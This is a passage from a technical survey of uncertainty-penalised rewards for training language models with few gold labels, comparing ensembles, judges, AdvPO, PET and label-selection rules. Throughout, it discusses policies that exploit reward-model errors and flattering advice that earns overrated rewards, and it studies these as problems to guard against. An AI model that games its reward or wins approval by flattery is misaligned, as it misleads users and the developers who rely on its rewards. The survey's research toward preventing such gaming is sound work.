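The researchers then compared four agents on partly simulated data, with 250 repetitions. The correction with fixed error rates was off by as much as 0.245 for one agent, and its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. It never ranked all four agents correctly. When the researchers instead obtained human labels for a random sample of each agent's own attempts, the largest bias was below 0.003. The intervals then contained the true rate 93.9% of the time when every attempt had the same chance of selection, and 95.0% when uncertain cases were selected more often.

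Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of attempt required far more labels. The researchers divided attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and counted a group as supported if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, the supported groups contained only 21% of the new agents' attempts. With 4,800 labels, they contained 80%, but the average error was still 0.077. Human labels for a random 12% of each agent's attempts kept the average error at about 0.02.

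Ameur and colleagues allow any success rate from 0 to 1 for attempts without usable labels. In one example, these attempts make up 20% of the total, so the agent's overall success rate ranges from 0.445 if they all failed to 0.645 if they all succeeded. The true rate, 0.525, is within this range, while extrapolating from short records gives 0.431, which is below it.

A company that monitors its assistant during training will check the results repeatedly. In simulations with up to 3,000 attempts, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

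### From averages to single rewards

These intervals are all for a policy's average, but training needs a reward for each answer. As the example of plain and reassuring answers showed, a correction that is right on average can leave individual rewards wrong. A curve fitted to the ratings has the same weakness, because sound advice and flattery with the same rating still earn the same reward.

The uncertainty of an average is also the wrong width to use in training, because a width affects the policy only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. Under the formula for the optimal policy, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. If the company subtracted the margin of error of its monthly average from every reward, it would train the same policy as with no penalty, unless some rewards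 reached the floor.

Judges are often less accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt than their overall results suggest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairwise comparisons. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

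Ratings reduce the number of gold labels needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.47 saves about 22% of the labels and one of 0.27 only about 7%. A judge that is useful for measuring a policy may therefore do little to narrow the widths that matter for training it. But in a test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum.

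### Ensembles that share errors

An ensemble estimates the uncertainty in each answer's reward from how much several reward models or judges disagree about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises earlier findings on how reliable this is. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using disagreement to decide which answers to label did no better than choosing at random. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles help more if their members already differ before reward training, but that a policy can still exploit errors that all members share.

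Afrin and Shihab explain why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all independent of each other. For J judges,

variance of the average judge's error = Var(shared) + Var(individual) / J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(individual),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part does not appear in the second formula. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the individual errors one of 0.1, a very large ensemble averages out the individual errors and keeps the shared one. A developer who subtracts 1.645 times the disagreement's standard deviation uses a width of 0.16. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this bound holds only 79% of the time instead of 95%, and further judges would not improve it.

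The developer cannot detect the shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, they give the same scores they would give if the answer were 0.3 better and they were right. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, as with the two reward functions that differ only on D advice.

Selecting the highest score increases the damage. When a policy writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab prove that this score overstates the answer's quality by at most

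√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. Here v is the variance of the average judge's error, and the proof assumes that large errors are no more frequent than under a normal distribution. With v = 0.04, as in the example, and 32 answers, the limit is 0.53.

The researchers also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where they could verify every answer. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models gave one on 13. The difference could easily be due to chance. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 problems, so both rules picked a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available. The language model that wrote the answers solved only about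 3% of the problems, which makes the test a poor guide to stronger models. In another test with several model families, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to use a small set of verified answers to put an upper limit on how much selection could overstate quality. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for error in that estimate was about 0.61. The limits were valid in every case, but they were never smaller than the largest possible error. They estimated that useful limits would require about 100,000 pairs. A less cautious method would need fewer, but the result shows that a few dozen gold labels can guarantee little about selected answers.

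A stronger judge cannot simply replace verified answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two other reward models that could serve as the reference. The two models' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which open-ended answers are overrated, depending on which model supplied the "gold" labels.

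*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with human labels on nine sets of judgements from seven benchmarks. Some of the judges were decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and a confidence score. On most of the sets with graded scales, these models were less confident when they were wrong. But passing uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the judges mostly made errors on the same cases. Human labels for the uncertain cases might help more, since people may not make the same errors.

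### Calibration on preference data

Other methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty from a single network or from small additions to one. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model
- an ensemble of light adjustments to the whole model
- a model that randomly switches off parts of its final layer and measures how much its answer probabilities vary
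- a linear reward with an elliptical width, similar to that of Hu and colleagues but using the language model's internal features.

The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 pairs of answers from one preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a different collection of pairs. They repeated the training with two other datasets. A method scored well if it was confident about pairs it ranked correctly and uncertain about pairs it ranked wrongly. The linear method led in most settings, but none of the four methods was best in all of them, and the underlying model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did considerably better when that model had already learned to predict preferences. Gains from larger models levelled off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

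To check the probabilities, *RewardUQ* grouped pairs with similar predictions. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of preferred answers was below 0.1, and the lower bounds exceeded the actual share by less than 0.01 on average. This is much weaker than showing that individual lower bounds are reliable, because a group's average lower bound can be correct while many bounds within the group are too high, and a very wide interval passes the check automatically. The test pairs also come from a fixed collection, whereas training produces answers that exploit the reward model. *RewardUQ* does not test any method in policy training.

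The study also notes that preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so one member of an ensemble can rate every answer a point higher than another and fit the data equally well. Their disagreement would then look like uncertainty, although they rank all answers identically. To prevent this, the researchers add a term to the training loss that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero. Gold labels on a fixed scale would avoid the problem.

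### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can also measure how unfamiliar an answer is without judging its quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, and they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward. The method requires sample answers but no gold labels.

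Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 answers per problem, and the answer with the highest penalised reward was selected. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains mostly other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, both at the number of generated answers that worked best and at 512.

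| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On familiar problems, the penalty removed most of the decline, so it must have lowered the rewards for overrated wrong answers more than those for correct ones. It also helped on the other two sets, but ignoring the reward worked better. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model had become so misleading that accuracy with the penalised reward still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. The penalty did not grow enough to offset the reward model's errors on the problems where they were largest.

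The experiment measures accuracy but not coverage. Yu and colleagues rescaled the reward and the penalty to a standard deviation of 1 each and chose the penalty's weight. The resulting score is useful for ranking answers, but it has no stated confidence level to check. The size of the penalty also depends on the small network's design. A larger network reproduced the features more accurately but made selection less accurate, probably because its errors were also small on unusual answers. The penalty was much less effective when the small network reproduced random features instead of the reward model's.

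Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer that ignored the expected format fell from first place to 996th out of 1,000 after the penalty. In another, a short, correct answer in the usual format rose from 976th to first. The penalty worked in both cases because familiar answers were more likely to be correct. But flattering advice would be familiar to a network that had learned from an assistant's past answers, so it would receive almost no penalty. The company would need gold labels to discover that the advice was overrated.

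### Experiments closest to the full method

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that trains a language model on a lower bound on the reward built from proxy labels and a small gold sample, though one may exist. Researchers have tested the parts separately. Xia and colleagues correct biased labels during language-model training but do not subtract a margin for uncertainty. Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues train on penalised rewards, but for simulated robots and simulated patients. Yu and colleagues penalise a language model's rewards, but only to choose among finished answers.

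Two recent papers come close by training on both true and estimated labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) considers a developer who can afford true labels for only some prompts. In each round, the model writes several answers to every prompt, and the developer chooses which prompts to label, taking into account where true labels would be most informative. For the other prompts, the method infers a label from the model's own answers. It then computes rewards from both kinds of label and updates the policy. The basic formulation does not lower the reward when a label is inferred.

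*MemReward* (2026) uses true labels for 20% of the training data and predicts the other rewards from similar examples. The researchers tested it on ten benchmarks with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Its predictions for the smaller model were correct in 83.8% of test cases. Training with 20% true labels came within 2.1 percentage points of training with all of them. With 70%, the gap fell to 0.48 points.

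Given these results, a penalty could improve training only slightly when a fifth of the data have true labels. But with 300 gold labels for a million conversations, the company would have true labels for only 0.03% of its data, and none for many kinds of advice.

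## How cautious training becomes

The lower bounds described so far can be valid and still useless for training. If the widths are so large that every answer gets the minimum reward, the policy has nothing to learn from. This happens when the company uses provably valid widths with a gold sample of a few hundred outcomes.

### Widths with a proof behind them

Suppose the company describes each answer by 50 features and has 200 gold labels spread evenly over them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ν = 1 and δ = 5%, the multiplier in the elliptical width from Hu and colleagues is

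1 + √(2 log 20 + 50 log 5) = 10.3.

Each feature has the equivalent of four labels, so for a typical answer the square root in the formula is 1/√5 and the width is 10.3/√5, or about 4.6. True rewards cannot exceed 1, so subtracting 4.6 lowers every answer's reward to the floor. The theorem that limits the shortfall requires an even larger multiplier, 2√(d log(2dN/δ)), which is about 51 here.

Extra labels reduce the width slowly. The company would need about 16,500 of them to reduce it to 1, and about 660,000 to reduce it to 0.2. If the multiplier stayed at 10.3, about 130,000 would be enough to reach 0.2, but the multiplier grows with the number of labels and reaches about 23.

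With a standard deviation of 0.36, as in the four-kinds example, a pointwise 95% width from four labels would be only 0.30. Requiring the bound to hold for all combinations of the 50 features at once raises the width to about 1.5. Most of the remaining width comes from the formula's allowance for the worst possible noise.

When all rewards are at the floor, only the KL penalty is left in the training objective, so the best policy is the reference policy. The guarantee is true, but the company could have had that policy without any gold labels.

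In their experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with an ensemble and subtracted k standard deviations from its lowest prediction, with

k = 25 × max(mean labelled reward − mean predicted reward of unlabelled data, 0) / mean labelled reward.

If the predicted mean is 10% below the labelled mean, k is 2.5, and the reward is about four standard deviations below the average prediction. All the experiments used the factor 25, which is a tuning choice that no theorem connects to a confidence level. A developer who tunes k gets rewards that differ from one another but loses the guarantee.

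### What the multiplier does

The four-kinds example shows how much depends on k. The table uses a reference policy that gives A, B and C advice in the same proportions as the gold sample, and a KL strength β of 0.05. The last column is the trained policy's average value if the corrected rewards are exactly right, in which case the reference policy's average would be 0.57.

| k | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C | Factor by which C's odds against A change | Average value |
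|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 55 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| 1.645 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| 2.22 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 3.29 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

C ranks first when k is below 2.22, and A ranks first when k is above it. B never ranks first. Setting k to 3.29 would make the bounds hold simultaneously for 100 kinds of advice, but the company would then train its assistant to give more A advice, which has the lowest corrected reward of the three.

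Even the ordinary 95% multiplier, k = 1.645, gives up most of the possible improvement. Training without a penalty raises the average value by 0.12 over the reference policy, while training with this multiplier raises it by about 0.015, an eighth as much. With k = 3.29, the trained policy is slightly worse than the reference policy, because the penalty is largest for rare kinds of advice and the best kind in this example is rare.

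Caution would be worth this loss if C were likely to be bad, but C is probably better than A. Its estimate is 0.20 higher, with a standard error of 0.12 on the difference, so without other information the chance that C is better is about 95%. If the company also knows that the values of different kinds of advice typically vary around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its best guess for C shrinks from 0.75 to 0.63, which is still well above A. This shrinkage already allows for the noise in the estimate, so the company needs another reason to go further and subtract a width, such as a very large number of kinds to choose from or a belief that harmful new advice is worse than a missed improvement. Greedy and pessimistic rules are both nearly minimax optimal, so worst-case theory gives little reason to prefer either.

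The company could instead train several policies with different multipliers and compare them on new gold labels, but this is practical only when the policies differ a lot. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 180 labels per policy to compare k = 0 with k = 1.645 in the table, and more than 2,500 per policy to compare k = 1.645 with k = 3.29.

### When the penalty cancels out

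The amount of caution also depends on how a developer turns rewards into updates. In many training methods, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the developer subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

This subtraction cancels any width that all the answers to a prompt share, as does the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose the company has 100 gold labels for career advice and five for advice about money, and it computes one width per topic. The width for money is more than four times as large, but it is the same for every answer to a question about money, so the penalty does not make training on these answers any more cautious.

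The floor at 0 is an exception. If the corrected rewards for a prompt range from 0.2 to 0.6, subtracting a shared width of 0.3 and raising any negative result to 0 leaves rewards from 0 to 0.3, which narrows the gap between the best and worst answers. A shared width of 0.7 puts all the rewards at 0. Each reward then equals the average, so the prompt affects training only through the KL penalty. For a topic without gold labels, this may be what the company wants, since the assistant's advice on that topic stays roughly as it was. The advice can still change, because training on other topics updates the same network.

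When an unsupported answer appears next to supported ones, training mainly discourages the unsupported one. With k = 1.645, three answers, one each of kinds A, B and C, earn an average reward of 0.52, so training pushes A and B down slightly and C up. If the policy also writes a D answer, which earns 0, the average falls to 0.39. Training then pushes A, B and C up by similar amounts and D down by much more. While the policy still gives D advice often, most of the reward signal goes into avoiding it and little into distinguishing C from A.

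Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. With two answers, the better one then always scores +1 and the other −1. The width penalty reduced C's lead over A from 0.20 to 0.05, but after this division both leads give the same update, so the penalty matters only if it reverses the order of the two answers.

### The lowest reward for everything unlabelled

The most cautious method ignores how uncertain each example is and gives all unlabelled data the lowest possible reward. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that this often works for simulated robots. Hu and colleagues point out that this method corresponds to an infinite k, while training on predicted rewards without a penalty corresponds to k = 0.

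Wrong rewards don't change the ranking of actions if they are all wrong by the same proportion. If a tenth of each action's records have labels and the rest count as zero, each action's average recorded reward is a tenth of its true value, and the best action still ranks first. If some actions have labels more often than others, training favours those actions. But keeping the unlabelled records gives the robot far more data about how its actions change its situation. Yu, Kumar and colleagues derive a bound in which the error from too little data can grow with the square of the task's length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only in proportion to the length.

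They also give a reason why zeros can do better than predicted rewards. Unlike a zero, a predicted reward can be too high, and training pushes the model toward actions whose rewards are too high.

The table shows their results for the one-legged hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. "Medium" recordings come from a moderately good policy. Higher scores are better.

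| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros | Zeros for selected data | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
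| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards helped in five of the seven cases. The largest gains came from expert recordings, which are useful even with wrong rewards because the training algorithm keeps the robot close to recorded behaviour. Zero rewards did the most damage when moderately good labelled runs were combined with a large number of random ones. Keeping only the unlabelled steps with a high estimated value fixed this, and it beat using labelled data alone in every row.

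These successes do not carry over to the advice company. An assistant that gives a single answer has no sequence of situations to learn about, which removes the main benefit. The drawback is also larger. With 300 gold labels among a million conversations, counting the rest as zero would shrink C's lead over A from 0.20 to 0.00006, so at β = 0.05, C's odds against A would rise by about 0.1%.

Even for robots, the result depends on the training algorithm. Zeros scored 95.9 in the last row of the table, but 4 when Hu and colleagues used a different algorithm and different amounts of data for the same combination of random and expert runs. Zhu and colleagues used the lowest reward as the label in their simulation of a brain implant and scored −1,205, worse than the −1,198 from ignoring the unlabelled data. In another simulation, using the lowest reward did more harm as they added unlabelled data.

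### When a moderate penalty pays

A penalty based on uncertainty should help most when the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data, and an experiment with simulated mazes supports this. Hu and colleagues divided recordings of a walking robot among several tasks, each with its own goal. In one version they assigned the recordings at random. In the other they assigned each recording to the task whose goal was closest to the robot's final position, which made the data for different tasks less alike. The table gives the scores with and without the penalty for two collections of recordings.

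| Recordings | Division among tasks | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | random | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| Second collection | random | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| First collection | by nearest goal | 26.2 | 40.0 |
| Second collection | by nearest goal | 20.2 | 53.2 |

The penalty made almost no difference with the random division and a large one with the other.

Some of the benefit might come from averaging ten reward models rather than from the penalty. Hu and colleagues checked this on four robot tasks in which the labelled and unlabelled runs differed greatly in quality. The penalised method scored 14 to 59 points higher than an unpenalised average of ten models. The largest gap, for a two-legged walking robot, is doubtful because the paper reports the penalised method's score as 77.6 in one place and 39.5 in another. A single unpenalised model scored 39.6 on the same task when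 the researchers stopped its training early.

Adding a second penalty can make training too cautious. Zhu and colleagues tried one version that penalises only uncertain rewards and another that also penalises uncertainty about what happens next. The version with both penalties did better when the unlabelled data came from a nearly optimal policy, but the version with only the reward penalty did better when the data were close to random, because random exploration had already shown the consequences of most actions. Developers of language models often use two penalties as well, since they usually keep the KL penalty when they add one for uncertainty.

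### Subtracting the variance

Some penalties use the variance of the reward instead of its standard error. Earlier work on language models subtracted a multiple of the variance between the members of an ensemble, according to Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

A *soft minimum* leads to the same form and also determines the multiple. It averages over the plausible rewards of an answer but gives more weight to low ones. If those rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the soft minimum is

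−β log E[exp(−r/β)] = μ − σ² / (2β).

β is again the KL strength. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward r multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β). With the soft minimum as the reward, the multiplier is the harmonic mean of these factors over all plausible values of r. A harmonic mean is small if a sizeable share of its terms are small, so an answer becomes much more likely only if nearly all the plausible rewards support it.

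At β = 0.05, the penalties for A, B and C are 0.009, 0.036 and 0.144, which leaves rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.61. This is like using k = 0.3 for A and k = 1.2 for C, because the penalty grows faster than the uncertainty. Four times as many labels cut the penalty to a quarter but only halve the width of an ordinary confidence interval. With normal errors, the penalized reward would lie below the true value about 62% of the time for A and 88% for C, so these rewards are not confidence bounds at a common level.

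The ranking now depends on β. If the company relaxes the KL penalty to β = 0.02, the soft minimum falls to 0.39 for C and 0.53 for A. C ranks below A once β is below about 0.034. With a fixed k, relaxing the KL penalty makes the policy follow the same ranking more strongly. The soft minimum partly offsets this by penalising uncertainty more as β falls.

The result for D depends on what the company assumes. If D's value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the soft minimum at β = 0.05 is 0.03. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 0.15. The gold sample cannot show which assumption is right, but D ranks far below the other kinds under both assumptions.

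### One worst case for the whole policy

Using a separate width for each answer treats every answer as if it were as bad as it could plausibly be, but these worst cases may not be possible together. If the data could be wrong about A or about C, but are unlikely to be badly wrong about both, a policy that gives both kinds of advice is safer than the individual widths imply.

Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a method called AdvPO. It looks for the single reward function, among those consistent with the data, that is worst for the policy as a whole. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a linear model, so the plausible coefficients form an ellipsoid as before. For a multiplier c, the two penalties are

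- for each answer separately: the average of c √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over the policy's answers
- for the whole policy: c √(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of φ over those answers.

The second penalty is never larger than the first, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths. The two are equal if all the answers have the same features.

In the four-kinds example, a multiplier of 2.80 gives an ellipsoid that has a 95% probability of containing the true values of A, B and C simultaneously. With separate widths, the highest bound is 0.47, for A. A policy that gives 50% A, 30% B and 20% C has an average bound of 0.45 with separate widths but 0.51 with the policy-level penalty. The policy-level penalty therefore favors hedging without weakening the guarantee. It doesn't help with D, whose value remains completely unknown.

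AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference answers, which can be people's answers or the model's own. The penalty then becomes c √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), where g is the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of the reference answers. The penalty is zero if the policy gives the same mix of advice as the reference. The result is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference, which is closer to what the company wants to know.

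Zhang and colleagues introduce the reference answers to keep the method from becoming too pessimistic, but whether they do so depends on how good the answers are. If the company uses its assistant's old answers, with the gold sample's mix of A, B and C, then no other mix has a positive lower bound on its improvement for any multiplier above about 1.72. The best policy under AdvPO would then be the old one. Better reference answers, such as examples written by experts, would pull the policy towards those answers instead.

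The experiments fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared the results by combining GPT-4's judgements with human ones. They describe the reference summaries as good and the reference dialogues as uneven. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against other methods. The remaining comparisons were ties.

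| AdvPO against | Dialogue, won | Dialogue, lost | Summaries, won | Summaries, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| No uncertainty penalty, with reference answers | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 39.0% |
| Separate penalty for each answer | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67.0% | 30.0% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74.0% | 17.0% |

On summaries, AdvPO led both ordinary training and its own version without reference answers by 57 percentage points. It led ordinary training with reference answers by only 16 points, so much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. This is surprising for ordinary training, because the reward of a reference answer doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting it can still make the updates less noisy. The 16-point lead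 is the best measure of what the uncertainty penalty adds. The table doesn't directly compare AdvPO without reference answers to the separate penalties.

The separate penalties, computed from the same last layer, also beat ordinary training, by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 on summaries, so even a relatively conservative penalty was better than none in this setting. The ellipsoid is less well justified than that of a true linear model, because the theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and omits a constant error term.

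### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can avoid computing widths altogether. Xu and colleagues adjust the reward model itself with a method called PET. They look for a reward model r that minimises

(value of the policy's answers under r − value of the reference answers under r) + η × (error of r on the preference data),

where the policy is the one that does best under r, and η is a weight. Each round of training has three steps.

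1. The model writes several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward under the current reward model.
2. The method lowers the reward of that answer relative to a reference answer.
3. It also adjusts the reward model to predict the recorded preferences well.

The recorded preferences limit how far the rewards can fall. A low reward for the selected answer increases the prediction error if people often preferred similar answers, but the reward can fall almost freely if the data contain little information about them. The weight η takes the place of k. A very large η makes the second term dominate and reduces the method to ordinary reward modelling, while a very small η allows training to disregard the data and lower the rewards of whichever answers the policy is most likely to produce.

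In the company's case, D advice would lose its high reward if the error term counted only gold labels, but would keep it if the term also counted users' ratings, because D has many high ratings. PET, like the other methods that learn from preferences, does not guard against a bias that raters share.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on the same task of summarising Reddit posts. When a reward model chose one of several generated summaries, its choice beat a human-written summary 32.0% of the time with an ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. It moved far from the original model but still performed about as well as or better than several established methods. On film reviews, where they knew the true reward, it scored significantly higher than the methods they compared it with.

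This is evidence that the KL penalty can be needlessly cautious once the reward is pessimistic. However, these results come from preference datasets far larger than a gold sample of a few hundred outcomes. With so few labels, many reward models would fit the data equally well, and searching for the most pessimistic one could lower the reward of nearly every new answer. PET's win rates also cannot be compared with AdvPO's, because the opponents differ.

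### Effects on the next gold sample

Caution in one round of training limits what the company can learn about C advice in the next. Suppose the company trains the assistant once, with β = 0.05, and then draws a new random gold sample of 189 answers from the new policy. Without a penalty, 67% of the policy's answers are C advice, so about 127 of the new labels are for C. With k = 1.645, C's share is 12%, which gives about 23 labels. With k = 3.29, its share is 0.8%, which gives about one or two.

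Suppose the new labels confirm the old averages and the company combines the two samples. At k = 1.645, C's bound rises from 0.55 to 0.65, while A's rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. C's lead grows, and the penalty shrinks by itself as evidence arrives. At k = 3.29, C's bound rises from 0.36 to 0.39 and A's from 0.45 to 0.48, so A stays ahead by the same margin, although C is the better kind of advice in this example. Because the penalty makes C rare, C's width stays large, and so does the penalty.

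High caution can make a later, less cautious round of training more dangerous. After a few retrainings, the company may discard old outcomes as out of date and rely on the latest sample alone. If it also drops the penalty, C's correction will rest on one or two labels, and about one time in five on none, because the cautious policy rarely gives C. A few lucky outcomes could then make C, or any other rare kind of advice, look far better than it is, and training would reinforce that advice. Keeping the old labels avoids this as long as the value of the advice has not changed. Otherwise the company has to collect gold labels for answers that its cautious policy rarely gives.

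## Where to spend further gold labels

More gold labels can make the lower bounds both more reliable and less cautious, but only if the company collects them for the answers that training picks. Training tends to pick answers whose early results happened to look good. If the company follows up a new random sample of those answers, the new outcomes are not biased by that selection. They also replace assumptions about unfamiliar answers with evidence and narrow the uncertainty interval, so good answers lose less of their reward.

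### How many labels change the ranking

In the four-kinds example, training with k = 3.29 favours A advice, because A's lower bound is 0.45 and C's is 0.36. Suppose the company follows up seven more C answers, raising C's gold labels from 9 to 16, and C's corrected reward stays at 0.75. C's standard error then falls from 0.12 to 0.36/√16 = 0.09, and its bound rises to 0.75 − 3.29 × 0.09 = 0.454. C now ranks first, because A's bound is 0.451.

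In general, a kind of advice with corrected reward r̂ overtakes a rival whose bound is ℓ once its number of labels exceeds

(k × 0.36 / (r̂ − ℓ))².

For C, this is 15.7. B would need 64 labels instead of its 36, because its corrected reward is only 0.60. If D turned out to be worth the 0.90 its raters gave it, seven labels would be enough. These numbers assume the company knows the standard deviation of the differences. If it estimates the standard deviation separately for each kind and uses the t distribution, C needs 22 labels.

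The table shows the effect of further labels for C when β is 0.05 and the corrected rewards are exactly right. The reference policy's average value is 0.57.

| Gold labels for C | Bound for C | Factor by which C's odds against A change | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 36 | 0.55 | 7.6 | 0.61 |
| 144 | 0.65 | 55 | 0.70 |

With 16 labels, the penalty only stops making C rarer. With 144, C and A have the same width, and C's odds rise as much as they would without a penalty.

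Labels for A cannot make C rank first, because A's outcomes contain no information about C and can only increase A's lead. Seven more labels for A would raise its bound by 0.002. An unlimited number would raise it to 0.55, and C would then need 36 labels to overtake it. Random follow-ups of the original mix are inefficient because only one answer in 21 is C advice and A's bound rises along with C's. The company would need about 225 more of these labels before C ranked first.

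The company should therefore choose its follow-ups from answers that look good without the penalty, even if it keeps the penalty when it sets training rewards. The new labels may also show that C is worse than it looked. If C is really worth 0.50 and the seven new outcomes average 0.50, its corrected reward falls to 0.64 and its bound to 0.34, and A stays ahead.

### A rule for choosing labels

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, derive a selection rule called SURE. They start from a fixed set of recorded steps without rewards and a budget for labelling some of them. After each round of labels, they compute the lower-bound reward of Hu and colleagues and train a policy on it. With high probability, that policy's shortfall is at most

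Γ + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² over the best policy's steps).

σ is the square root in the elliptical width, and α is its multiplier. Reward labels cannot reduce Γ, the error from limited data on how one situation leads to the next, so new labels should be chosen to reduce the second term. That term depends on uncertainty about the steps the best policy would take. For an assistant that gives a single answer, only the second term remains, and it is the same as the earlier limit of twice the average width, except that a root mean square replaces the average.

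The researchers then calculate how much one more label helps. Let μ be the distribution of steps that matter and Σ the average of φφᵀ over it. Labelling an example with features φ lowers the average of σ² by

φᵀΛ⁻¹ΣΛ⁻¹φ / (1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

With one feature for each kind of advice and ν = 1, this equals

(share of the kind in μ) / ((n + 1)(n + 2)),

where n is the number of labels the kind already has. The denominator is 21,170 for A, 110 for C and 2 for D. Another C label is therefore worth more than another A label unless the best policy gives A more than 190 times as often as C. If D has a share of just 1%, its first label is worth more than another C label unless C's share exceeds 55%.

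Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so SURE constructs a stand-in for μ in each round:

1. It takes the recorded steps with the highest estimated value under the current policy as targets.
2. It estimates how likely each unlabelled step is to lead to those targets, using *successor features*, the discounted sum of the features that the policy is expected to meet from that step onwards.
3. It turns these estimates into a distribution and mixes it with the distribution of the recorded data.
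4. It multiplies each step's weight in the mixture by σ²/(1 + σ²) and selects the steps with the highest scores.

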